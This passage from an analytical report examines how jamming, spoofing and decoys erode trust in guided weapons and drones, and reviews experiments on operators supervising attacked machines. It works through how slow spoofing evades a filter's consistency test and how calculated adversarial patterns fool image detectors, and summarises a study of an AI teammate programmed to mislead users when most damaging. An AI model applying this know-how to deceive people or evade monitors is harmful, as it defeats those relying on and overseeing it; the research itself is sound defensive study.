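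Other accounts disagree about the speed of the decline. Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, who told Congress that Excalibur went from 70% when first used in Ukraine to 6% after six weeks. That is hard to reconcile with several accounts that the shells, which arrived in March 2022, began to miss in March 2023. In July 2023, The Economist quoted a Western official who said that Excalibur was hitting its targets again, although the Ukrainian researchers recorded 7% for that month.

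The assessments attribute the shell's reduced effectiveness to GPS jamming. The Economist thought it more likely that Russia was jamming the radar fuze, which tells the shell when to explode, so some shells may have landed in the right place but destroyed nothing. Kyiv Post also suggests human error. Crews in a hurry may have skipped steps when programming the shell, which requires special calculations, and spotters may have supplied coordinates from an older map system or got the target's height wrong. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and nobody has explained why.

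Jamming still looks like the main cause, because other satellite-guided weapons also had trouble. The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, reached Ukraine in February 2023, and its success rate dropped within weeks. The Americans sent more resistant guidance systems in May. Russian countermeasures pushed the hit rate to a low in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bomb. The GBU-39, a smaller guided bomb that arrived in November 2023, hit its target nearly 90% of the time despite the jamming.

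### Why gunners put the shell aside

Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped firing Excalibur even before the United States ended deliveries. An artillery commander in the 45th Brigade mentioned problems with accuracy and said his unit had given up the shell in early 2023. The assessments attribute the decline in use to the time-consuming programming. The two explanations are compatible, since the extra work is worthwhile for a shell that hits half the time but hardly so for one that hits about once in 17.

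The gunners appear to have reacted to misses, whatever they knew about the GPS signals. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief of acquisition, said of soldiers given another disappointing weapon that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". If each shot is independent, a shell with a 55% hit rate misses three times in a row in 9% of cases, while a shell with a 6% hit rate does so in 83%. Three straight misses therefore strongly suggest that something is wrong, but they do not show whether the fault lies in the GPS signal, the fuze or the coordinates.

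Excalibur is therefore a case of bad data leading slowly to lost trust, and the gunners wasted shells finding out about the jamming.

Better equipment can regain soldiers' trust. The American company Skydio told researchers that its older X2 drone, which used fixed radio frequencies, failed under Russian jamming and damaged the company's reputation among Ukrainian troops. After more than 30 visits to Ukraine, its engineers produced a drone that resists jamming and navigates without GPS. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to the country.

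Excalibur is an automated weapon, but it contains no model that learned from examples, so it has no training data to poison and no image classifier to deceive. When it misses, engineers can work through a known set of equations to find out why, which is much harder with a trained model. Like AI systems, however, it depends on data from outside. It earned its reputation when nobody was interfering with the satellite signal, and interference made its hit rate collapse without any change to the shell, much as decoys reduce the accuracy of an unchanged image classifier.

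The decline can also be reversed, as Russia has since shown with its satellite-guided bombs. It fitted them with multi-element antennas, which compare the directions of incoming signals and filter out the false ones. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* reports that these antennas grew from four elements to sixteen. On a stretch of front studied in 2025, bombs struck the tree belts where Ukrainian troops shelter 1.3 times as often as chance would predict. On a different stretch in 2026, the figure was between about 2 and 3.5. A soldier on the Zaporizhzhia front recalled that in 2024 and 2025 "you could go to sleep" during such an attack, a judgment that was reasonable then but could have got him killed in 2026.

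### Testing a fix against motion sensors

A navigation system can catch false satellite signals by comparing them with readings from its motion sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The system starts from a known position and adds up its movements to estimate its current position. Radio signals can't falsify the sensors, but small sensor errors accumulate, so the estimate slowly drifts and needs satellite fixes to correct it.

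A program called a Kalman filter usually combines the two. Before each fix it predicts the position from the motion sensors, along with how far the fix should typically differ from that prediction. For a single coordinate, it can then score the fix:

score = (disagreement ÷ expected error)²

Engineers often reject a fix that scores above 3.84, because genuine fixes with bell-curve errors exceed that only one time in 20. Suppose the expected error is 10 metres. If a spoofer shifts the position by 40 metres at once, the fix scores (40/10)² = 16 and the filter rejects it. A 5-metre shift scores only (5/10)² = 0.25 and passes. If the filter then adopts the false position, it measures the next 5-metre shift from there, which also scores 0.25. After eight such fixes, the system is 40 metres off and has rejected none of them.

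Real filters move only part of the way towards each fix, which gives them a better chance of withstanding the attack. The table shows the same attack on a filter that adopts each fix in full and on one that moves a fifth of the way, assuming that the motion sensors are otherwise accurate and the expected error stays at 10 metres.

| Fix | Total false shift | Disagreement and score, full adoption | Disagreement and score, one-fifth |
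|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 5 m, 0.25 | 5 m, 0.25 |
| 4 | 20 m | 5 m, 0.25 | 14.8 m, 2.18 |
| 7 | 35 m | 5 m, 0.25 | 19.8 m, 3.90 (rejected) |

The filter that gives less weight to each satellite fix lags behind the false signal, so the disagreement grows until the test catches it at the seventh fix. But a spoofer can avoid detection by shifting the false position more slowly. At 3 metres per fix, the disagreement levels off at 15 metres, which scores 2.25 and passes the test indefinitely. Designers could give satellite fixes even less weight, but the filter would then correct the sensors' own drift more slowly. A lower test threshold would catch more attacks but also reject more genuine fixes.

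Jamming before spoofing weakens the test further, because a system's uncertainty grows while it has no fixes. If the expected error has reached 25 metres when a false signal appears, a sudden shift of 40 metres scores only 2.56 and passes. Some experts suspected that Iran used a related trick to capture a CIA drone in December 2011. Iran would have jammed the encrypted military signal so that the drone fell back on the civilian one, then spoofed the civilian signal. Shepard and colleagues consider Iran's own account of the capture highly questionable.

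Motion sensors also limit a bomb's error when the GPS signal is lost rather than faked. A JDAM should land within about 5 metres of its target with GPS and within 30 metres without it, but some bombs in Ukraine missed by as much as 1.2 km. False signals may be one explanation. However, the 30-metre figure assumes that the bomb flies for no more than 100 seconds and gets a good starting position from the aircraft, and the long-range version that Ukraine received can glide for up to 80 km, which takes longer than that. According to leaked documents that The Economist cites, the Americans helped fix the problem by making sure that the bombs had a good GPS signal before leaving the plane, so a poor starting position probably explains some of the misses.

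How much weight a weapon gives each navigation source matters as much as how many sources it has. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* reports that Russian missiles and long-range drones can navigate by tracking their own movement or by sight, but default to satellite navigation when it is available. The Ukrainian unit Night Watch exploits this by transmitting false signals. Its commander says that 58 of 59 Kinzhal missiles missed as a result, and the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces confirmed the figure. The claim still comes from the people who run the system, and Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* notes that interference is sometimes hard to distinguish from a missile's own failure in flight.

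### Guidance by camera

Britain's Storm Shadow missile is less susceptible to jamming, Ukrainian officials say, partly because it also compares the terrain below with an internal map. The technique dates from the 1950s, and cheap chips and trained vision models now let drones use it too. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the defence ministry's June 2026 account of how Ukraine's longer-range drones do this. Cameras scan roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and onboard software matches these features to stored satellite images. An operator flies the drone to its assigned area, where the software takes over.

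This removes the need for a satellite signal in flight but requires current images. The bombing described by UA.News destroyed nearly all the tree belts in one area within a few months, so an image from the spring might match the ground poorly by autumn.

Pilots of small attack drones steer by live video, so they can often do without GPS, but a jammer can cut the radio link between pilot and drone. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in an article carried by Mint that electronic warfare (EW) suppresses 70% to 95% of the radio-controlled drones detected in his sector. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian army study with 38 participants, quotes an interviewee who flies modified consumer drones on 30 km round trips "if we are lucky and there is no EW".

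Many Russian jammers protect only the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how a drone pilot can lock on to the target from outside that zone. The pilot finds the target on the video and flips a switch, and a square appears around it. One algorithm then follows the target in the picture while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves, so losing the link to the pilot no longer matters much. One company sells the necessary camera and computer board for $50 to $100.

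CSIS gives success rates of about 10–20% for drones without automatic guidance and 70–80% with it. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Several interviewees agreed on them, but manufacturers have a commercial interest in the technology. The same study puts highly skilled pilots at 30–50% without automatic guidance, so it would roughly double their success rate. If the 70–80% figure counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, it leaves out those lost on the way. The study also defines success as striking within a "reasonable radius", so a hit on a tank may count even where the armour is thick.

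Trials can settle some of this because, unlike battlefield anecdotes, they test every drone on the same task. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes large tests by Ukraine's defence ministry and the state technology agency Brave1 in 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it.

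Crews' accounts are mostly favourable. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex on a strike at 20 km against what seemed to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often still needs improvement and that its performance varies with battlefield conditions. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer known as "Jack" calls the present stage "task-level autonomy", which covers jobs such as tracking a target or flying the final approach.

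In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, by the defence ministry's count.

### Less trust in one machine, more reliance on another

Hostile signals thus helped to drive Excalibur out of use while making soldiers depend more on drones that fly the last few hundred metres alone. If insecure data simply made soldiers distrust automation, an army that had watched Excalibur fail should have been wary of these drones.

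Excalibur needs a faint satellite signal, which a transmitter on the ground can overwhelm, whereas a drone that has locked onto its target needs only the images from its own camera. The enemy can still deceive the camera with decoys or paint, but an ordinary jammer does not affect it. Soldiers moved to data that the enemy found harder to disrupt, as someone who thinks warranted trust depends on sound data would recommend.

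Gunners and drone pilots also had different alternatives. A gunner who gives up Excalibur can still fire ordinary shells, which need no signal, while a drone pilot who gives up automatic guidance has to rely on a radio link that may fail just before impact. Mex's remark that he could not have hit the tank otherwise therefore shows that he relied on the guidance, but not necessarily that he trusted it.

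Some of the growth in AI guidance would probably have happened without jamming, because flying drones by hand has other problems. A low-flying drone can lose its link behind a hill. Video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which is too late to hit a fast vehicle. Soldiers can learn the automatic functions in a day or less, whereas flying by hand takes long practice.

Jamming blocks data without altering it, so spoofing would be a better test of a claim about data integrity in the narrow sense.

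Some drone crews have avoided jamming without AI by using drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so radio jammers cannot block either. These drones are slower and less manoeuvrable, but a person can steer them all the way to the target.

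## Experiments with operators whose machines are under cyberattack

In a laboratory, researchers can tamper with a machine at a chosen moment and record whether its operator notices. American teams have done this with drones and a remote-controlled truck, mostly in the 2010s. Some of them built on a psychological theory that operators must be suspicious to notice an attack, and that suspicion differs from distrust.

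### Suspicion and distrust

*The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) reviews work from fields as different as marketing and neurology. It defines suspicion as a state in which a person is uncertain, perceives that someone may intend harm, and thinks harder than usual, all at the same time. The harder thinking might include searching for other explanations of something that doesn't fit. A drone operator whose map freezes may be uncertain and look hard for the cause, but if he blames bad software, he isn't suspicious in this sense.

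An operator can distrust a machine without being uncertain about it. One who knows that a target identifier is poor expects it to fail and can simply ignore it, while a suspicious operator has not made up his mind. Bobko and colleagues propose that distrust can trigger suspicion and that trust inhibits it. If so, operators with good reason to trust a machine will be slow to suspect that someone has tampered with it.

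Hewlett (2020), in *Human Detection of Attacks Against Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that people often noticed anomalies caused by attacks but frequently attributed them to technical failure. A crew that makes this mistake may restart the machine and carry on while the attacker still has access.

*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) summarises a programme of studies for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In preliminary results from one study of 370 people, suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. The researcher had predicted this pattern, reasoning that suspicion takes too much mental effort to sustain. In another experiment, people grew more suspicious after a group discussion, particularly if the researchers had planted someone in the group to voice suspicion. Those participants were judging videos of students who might have cheated, so it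 is only a guess that one wary crew member would have the same effect on a drone crew.

### A monitor for illogical behaviour

Operators usually can't see tampering directly, so engineers at the University of Virginia built a monitor called Sentinel to look for it. Barry Horowitz, one of the engineers, describes it in AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*. Sentinel compares events that should occur together. It reports a likely attack if a waypoint on the drone's route changes without a command from the pilot, or if the camera turns somewhere other than where the pilot pointed it. In December 2014 the team flew a drone in Georgia and tested Sentinel against these and other attacks. Horowitz calls the results positive.

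The team also ran tabletop simulations with active military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The monitor reported attacks and suggested remedies, such as switching from GPS to motion sensors. The pilots found the reports useful but did not always respond as the designers had expected. One would have ended the operation anyway, because other parts of the attack might follow. Another wanted a cybersecurity expert on call. A third worried that an enemy might attack the monitor itself and trick him into a bad decision.

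*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in the group's earlier work, operators without special preparation could not respond in time or choose remedies reliably, even after the system had detected the attack. The operators did not know what an attack could do, how well the remedies worked or how quickly the attacker might react to them.

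### Officers with an unreliable alarm

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, tested what happens when a sentinel, which monitors a machine for cyberattacks, is wrong. Thirty-two US Air Force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle equipped with a sentinel in eight scenarios. The researchers measured each officer's suspicion and response time, and graded how desirable each response was. *System-Aware Cybersecurity* (Beling, Horowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes the vehicle as a remote-controlled truck at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, with missions ranging from training in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East.

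Attacks and alerts occurred in four combinations:

| | Sentinel alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Correct warning: suspicion rose | Missed attack: 17.2% of responses less desirable, 21.9% over-reliant |
| **No attack** | False alarm: 95.3% of responses highly desirable | Normal operation |

These percentages correspond to 11, 14 and 61 of 64 responses. Since 32 officers would give 64 responses in two scenarios, the eight scenarios were probably divided evenly among the four combinations. If the less desirable and the over-reliant responses do not overlap, 25 of the 64 responses to missed attacks fell short, compared with 3 of the 64 responses to false alarms. Over-reliance here presumably meant assuming that all was well because the sentinel had raised no alert, a form of automation bias.

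An alert without an attack did not raise the officers' suspicion. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay's doctoral dissertation on the experiments, explains that alerts lead operators to search more widely for information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. After a false alarm, the officer finds the truck following its route, so his uncertainty ends and he has no reason to think that anyone means harm. The officers seem to have treated the alert as a reason to look, which is what a designer would want.

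Checking an alert works only if the operator has reliable information to check it against. For a later experiment with drones, Kim and colleagues proposed scenarios in which the attacker changes the drone's route and falsifies the ground display to hide the change. An operator who checked an alert against that display would conclude that the alert was false.

In the missed attacks, the officers received no alert but grew suspicious anyway. They looked for more information and took longer to respond, and their decisions varied widely. Many evidently sensed that something was wrong but didn't know what to do about it. Gay and colleagues point out that military operators normally learn to trust their systems.

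Across the experiment, greater suspicion was associated with slower and less desirable responses. Beling and colleagues state that response times rose with suspicion. Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which read literally would mean that suspicious officers were faster. The dissertation's wording is consistent with Beling and colleagues' account if a higher time score meant a quicker response.

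Beling and colleagues ask whether armed forces should prefer more or less suspicious operators. The correlation between suspicion and poor performance is only weak evidence for preferring trusting ones. A missed attack is a hard situation, which would make officers both more suspicious and more likely to err even if suspicion itself did no harm. Part of the correlation also follows from how the researchers measured performance, since searching for information takes time and they counted slow responses against the officer. Selecting operators requires knowing whether a suspicious officer does worse than a trusting one in the same scenario.

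If the scenarios were evenly divided, the sentinel was no more informative than a coin toss, because half of its alerts were false and an attack was under way half the times it gave no alert. Researchers need enough cases of each kind to compare them, and Kim and colleagues planned the same even split for the drone experiment, with three scenarios of each kind. But officers who noticed the pattern had good reason to ignore the sentinel. They also knew that they were in an experiment, which may have made them more wary. Over-reliance would probably be more common on real missions, where nobody expects an attack.

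The experiment is also small and fairly old. The team presented early findings in 2016, well before the AI-guided drones now in use in Ukraine.

### Checking a drone's position by eye

Spoofing can falsify a drone's reported position, but the drone's camera still shows the ground actually below it. At Duke University, Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018) tested whether operators could catch false positions by comparing the camera's view with the map (*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*).

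The 36 participants were between 19 and 34 years old, and half had little experience of video games. Each completed two simulated missions of 18 minutes, one with three drones and one with six. Their main job was to count road intersections in the camera image when a drone reached a target, while keeping the drones out of danger zones. Each participant also received 15 warnings that a drone might be under attack, seven of them false. When an attack was real, the drone had turned 30 to 60 degrees off course 10 to 20 seconds before the warning. After each warning, the participant had to decide whether to override the drone and send it home.

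Without formal training, participants correctly judged 78% of the real warnings and 84% of the false ones. In 65% of the sessions, they were right more than 80% of the time. With eight real warnings and seven false ones, these rates imply that about 23% of the drones that participants declared safe were under attack.

Zhu and colleagues report that only 17% of participants lost a drone through wrong decisions. That figure looks too low, because they count 12 such participants out of 36, which is a third. Twelve is 17% of the 72 sessions, not of the participants.

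Checking for attacks did not measurably harm the main task. Participants who spent longer on the checks, or were better at them, counted intersections about as accurately as the others. But every session included warnings, so there was no measure of how well participants would have counted without them. The two tasks may have competed for attention, since participants who spent more time counting judged fewer warnings correctly (a correlation of −0.28). Supervising six drones instead of three left the detection rate unchanged, but damage from danger zones more than tripled.

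Slower decisions were also more often wrong (a correlation of −0.38). Zhu and colleagues infer that early detection is better, but the more likely explanation is that difficult cases take longer and lead to more errors. Differences in difficulty may also explain some of the pattern among the Air Force officers.

In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues analysed 641 location checks, grouping them by what the participants had compared. The 36 participants were apparently the same people.

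| Feature compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes of terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as an unusual building | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Road patterns had the lowest error rate, with about 57 errors in 380 checks against 52 in 261, but the difference could be chance. Participants also chose what to look at, so they may have used roads mainly where the roads were distinctive.

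Elfar and colleagues used the results to design a program that prompts operators to check a machine's reported position. It plans routes over ground where a false position would stand out, schedules checks at those points and limits their number to avoid overloading the operator.

The Duke participants had an easier task than a real crew would. They always received a warning, so the experiment left out attacks that the detector misses. Over a fifth of the officers' responses to such attacks had been over-reliant. The hijacked drones also turned sharply, whereas a careful attacker would move a drone off course gradually, as the Texas researchers did with the yacht. Elfar and colleagues assume this kind of attacker in their model. If the drone is only slightly off its reported position, the roads in the picture will look much like the roads on the map.

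### An AI teammate trained to mislead

Operators can check a position against the ground, but an AI's advice is harder to check. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), funded by the US Army Research Office, studied 25 teams of three university students who played a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a question alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed it, and then divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they believed. The team scored only the points it had given to whoever was right, so misplaced trust lowered its score.

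For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, a program chose when the AI would answer wrongly, to do the most harm. The students did not know this. Musaffar and colleagues tried two versions of the program. Scores fell clearly below the level of the first ten rounds for the 13 teams that faced the more effective version. The drop for the 12 teams that faced the other version was small enough to be due to chance.

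The students heard the correct answer after every round, and they learned to distrust the AI, giving its answers fewer points as its errors mounted. But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the students learned this only after the harm was done. An officer who approves a target may wait weeks to find out whether the AI was right, or never find out, so his trust would adjust even more slowly, if at all.

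Slow feedback would also hinder the attacker. The program needed a record of who had been right so far, which is easy to get in a trivia game but rarely available elsewhere. Musaffar and colleagues therefore believe the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world.

The study had no teams whose AI stayed honest for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or harder questions may explain part of the fall. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the two versions of the program had significantly different effects. The study also had no AI that became less accurate at random, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from well-timed deception and how much from wrong answers in themselves.

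Using language models to make the judgement instead did not help. Musaffar and colleagues gave four models records of the games and asked them to divide the points. All four scored significantly worse once the attack began, including the one that did slightly better than the students overall.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Decision-support systems often give reasons to help users judge their recommendations. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether people can still judge an answer when the reasons are false. Their 205 participants, from an American university and an online work platform, each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong but had explanations meant to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they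 based the rating on.

| Basis of the rating | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

Participants relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, and when they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge offers some protection. It does, but mainly by helping people recognise right answers. Participants who used their own knowledge trusted right answers much more than the others did, but trusted wrong answers only slightly less.

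Trust in the wrong answers was about one point higher on the scale for medium and hard questions than for easy ones. This is a problem for headquarters, where officers are most likely to want an AI's help with questions they can't answer themselves.

Fan and colleagues had discarded the least convincing explanations, so the results apply to well-made deception. They measured trust rather than reliance, and a participant who rates an answer at 4.5 might still check it before acting on it. Soldiers with professional training might also be harder to fool in their own field. Still, the result makes it more plausible that forged source data would have reassured the Israeli soldiers in the targeting experiment as much as genuine data.

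### Trusting the detector

Soldiers cannot adjust their trust in a machine to account for tampering that nobody notices. Trusting a machine that has an attack detector therefore also means trusting the detector, including when it reports no attack.

Suppose that an enemy attacks on one mission in 100, and that the detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other missions. Over 10,000 missions:

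| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missions with an attack | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 missions without one | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15%, are real. When there is no alert, there is no attack in all but 10 of 9,415 cases. An operator who relies on the lack of an alert is therefore well calibrated, but will still miss all ten of those attacks.

Operators can learn the false alarm rate from experience, because they check an alert and find nothing. They can't learn the rate of missed attacks this way, because a missed attack looks like an ordinary mission unless later damage reveals it. If the enemy found a method that the detector never caught, alerts would fall from 585 to 495, and the drop would look like good news, as it does when an enemy hides targets.

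Testers therefore have to measure the miss rate by staging attacks, as the Virginia team did in Georgia, and tell the operators the result. That rate applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and a capable enemy will look for others.

The pilot at Creech who asked whether the monitor might itself be attacked raised a potentially endless problem, because each monitor could need another to guard it. Horowitz answers that a monitor can be much simpler than the machine it protects, which makes it easier to secure. Sentinel's monitoring functions took 300 to 500 lines of code. The prototype ran three versions of the software on three makes of computer with three operating systems, compared their outputs to find a corrupted one, and switched control among them at random every few seconds. This makes the monitor hard to corrupt, but it still can't detect an attack that causes no illogical behaviour.

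SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report from a research centre sponsored by the US Defense Department, recommends simulator training that teaches pilots to keep an appropriate level of suspicion "even when no alert has been issued". That would help with missed attacks, but people seem unable to stay suspicious for long. Scheduled checks like those of Elfar and colleagues are more promising, because an operator can compare the camera with the map every few minutes without feeling suspicious.

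## Decoys and altered appearances that deceive image recognition

The Duke participants could detect a false position because the drone's camera still showed the real ground. An enemy can also deceive the camera, without tampering with the drone or its radio link, by changing what is in front of it. Because of jamming, many drones now navigate and aim by camera, which makes such deception more worthwhile.

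### How a small change alters the answer

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. An image classifier calculates a score from these numbers and picks a class, such as "aircraft" or "no aircraft". Training adjusts the calculation until most of the example pictures fall on the correct side of a boundary between the classes. The examples do little to constrain the boundary in regions they don't cover, so it may run where no person would put it.

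An evasion attack adds a change d to an image x so that the model's answer for x + d differs from its answer for x, although a person would see the same object in both. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score, with a positive score meaning "aircraft". The picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a bomber scores +3. A standard formula converts that score to a 95% probability of an aircraft. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative weight, all by 0.06. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0006, but together they lower it by 6. The new score is −3, so the probability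 of an aircraft falls to 5%.

Random speckle of the same strength would typically move the score by about 0.06, because most of the small effects cancel. A model can therefore pass every test with noisy pictures and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights. Real networks have curved boundaries, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 km from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. A year later, Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to a Barents Observer report relayed by DroneXL (2024).

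Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told a panel on 13 September 2024 that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", according to the CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. In that passage she spoke only of "the adversary", did not say why anyone had laid the tyres, and cited no test. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* nevertheless presented her remark as American confirmation of Russia's purpose.

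She was also discussing software that sifts through overhead imagery for analysts, whereas The War Zone's theory concerns missiles such as Storm Shadow, which use an infrared camera to find the target in the last stage of flight. Tyres could defeat one of these systems without defeating the other. In 2023 The War Zone had suggested that tyres might break up a bomber's infrared outline and so confuse missiles that match the camera's image to a stored one, but it added that nobody knew how well this worked.

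CNN collected other explanations for the tyres in 2023. Steffan Watkins, a researcher who tracks aircraft, suggested that they could stop fragments from an explosion above the plane, depending on the warhead. Francisco Serra-Martins, whose company's drones Ukrainian forces have used, thought the tyres might reduce the bombers' heat signature, though infrared cameras would still detect the planes. A NATO official believed the tyres were meant to protect against drones but did not know whether they would have any effect.

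The armour theory fits the bombers at Olenya poorly. Twenty truck tyres a metre across would cover about 16 square metres of a wing more than 20 metres long, so most fragments would miss them, but the tyres could still disrupt the wing's outline. More than one explanation could be true, and old tyres cost so little that the Russians didn't need to be sure which applied.

Moore himself was concerned about how long it takes to retrain a model. If teaching it to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Central Command had therefore picked five companies from about 100 applicants to supply software that lets users label new pictures and retrain a model themselves. It planned to have users try the software without help from the companies' engineers.

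### Painted aircraft and false targets

Decoys create false targets, unlike tyres, which help to hide real ones. The War Zone reports that Russia has painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, close to the real aircraft. A Russian naval base has a painted outline of a submarine with a fake sail, the tower on a submarine's hull. Both sides in the war have used physical decoys, and Ukraine had used more of them by September 2024, according to The War Zone.

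What a decoy must imitate depends on the sensor and its position. A bomber painted on the ground may pass for real in a single photograph taken from directly overhead, but it casts no shadow and looks flat from other angles. A wooden or inflatable replica has roughly the right shape from every side, but gives off no engine heat unless someone adds a heater. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be convincing, because advanced algorithms would lead an enemy to discount it immediately. In his view, a decoy now has to reproduce the aircraft's signature and the normal pattern of activity around it.

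A missile strike on a decoy does not prove that image recognition failed, since a person may have chosen the target from the same picture. Good replicas fool people as well as machines. But an analyst can still recognise a bomber covered in tyres, so having a person check the machine's answers is a much better safeguard against tyres than against a good replica.

### Printed patterns on cars

Someone who has a copy of the enemy's model can calculate which pattern will disrupt it most, then print that pattern and attach it to a vehicle. But the attacker no longer controls the pixels. Glare washes out colours, distance merges fine details into a single pixel, and a view from the side squashes the pattern. Researchers therefore simulate many conditions and look for the pattern that works best across them:

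choose pattern p to minimise the average of score(p, c) over all conditions c

Here c is a combination of angle, distance and light, and the score is the model's confidence that it has found a vehicle. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adds penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

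A camouflage pattern that works well on average can still fail badly in some conditions. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, focus on the conditions where their camouflage works worst. They printed it and several older designs as stickers for a 1:24 model car, took about 1,200 photographs of each, and ran the photographs through YOLOv3, a widely used program that locates and names objects. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the program misses vehicles or reports false ones.

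| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| GCAC, an older design | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

In normal light the older design was almost as effective as the new one, but in low light it did little.

The camera was 20 to 50 cm from the model, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. Small models are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which appears to be the source of the GCAC design, also used 1:24 cars for its "real-world" tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected camouflage onto scenes with a 3D-printed car 18 cm long, and the detector missed the car in every test sample. Such tests show that a pattern can still work when photographed, but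 they do not show that it would work when covered in mud or seen through half a kilometre of haze.

Woo and Lee report results for full-size cars, filmed from about 40 metres up on a building and from a drone at 60 metres. The pattern was either a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof or strips on the ground around the car. Their table of field results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that paper.

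| Position of pattern | Place | Confidence left, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | Street | 20–34% |
| Ground | Street | 43% and 75% |
| Roof | Car park | 21%, 51% and 75% |

These figures show how much of the detector's confidence remains, not how often it detects the car. If a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a pattern that leaves 75% of the confidence lowers the score to 0.675, and the detector still reports the car. A pattern that leaves 20% lowers the score to 0.18, so the car no longer appears on the display.

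The ground strips reduced confidence more than the roof sheet in simulation, but the roof sheet did better outdoors. Woo and Lee think this is because the sheet moves with the car, whereas small errors in placing the strips or a change of viewpoint can spoil their effect.

The simulations also included random patterns, which an attacker can make without knowing the model. The detection scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

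| Position | No pattern | Random pattern | Calculated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 56 | 20 | 6 |
| Ground, around the car | 56 | 27 | 7 |
| Ground, two sides only | 56 | 40 | 11 |

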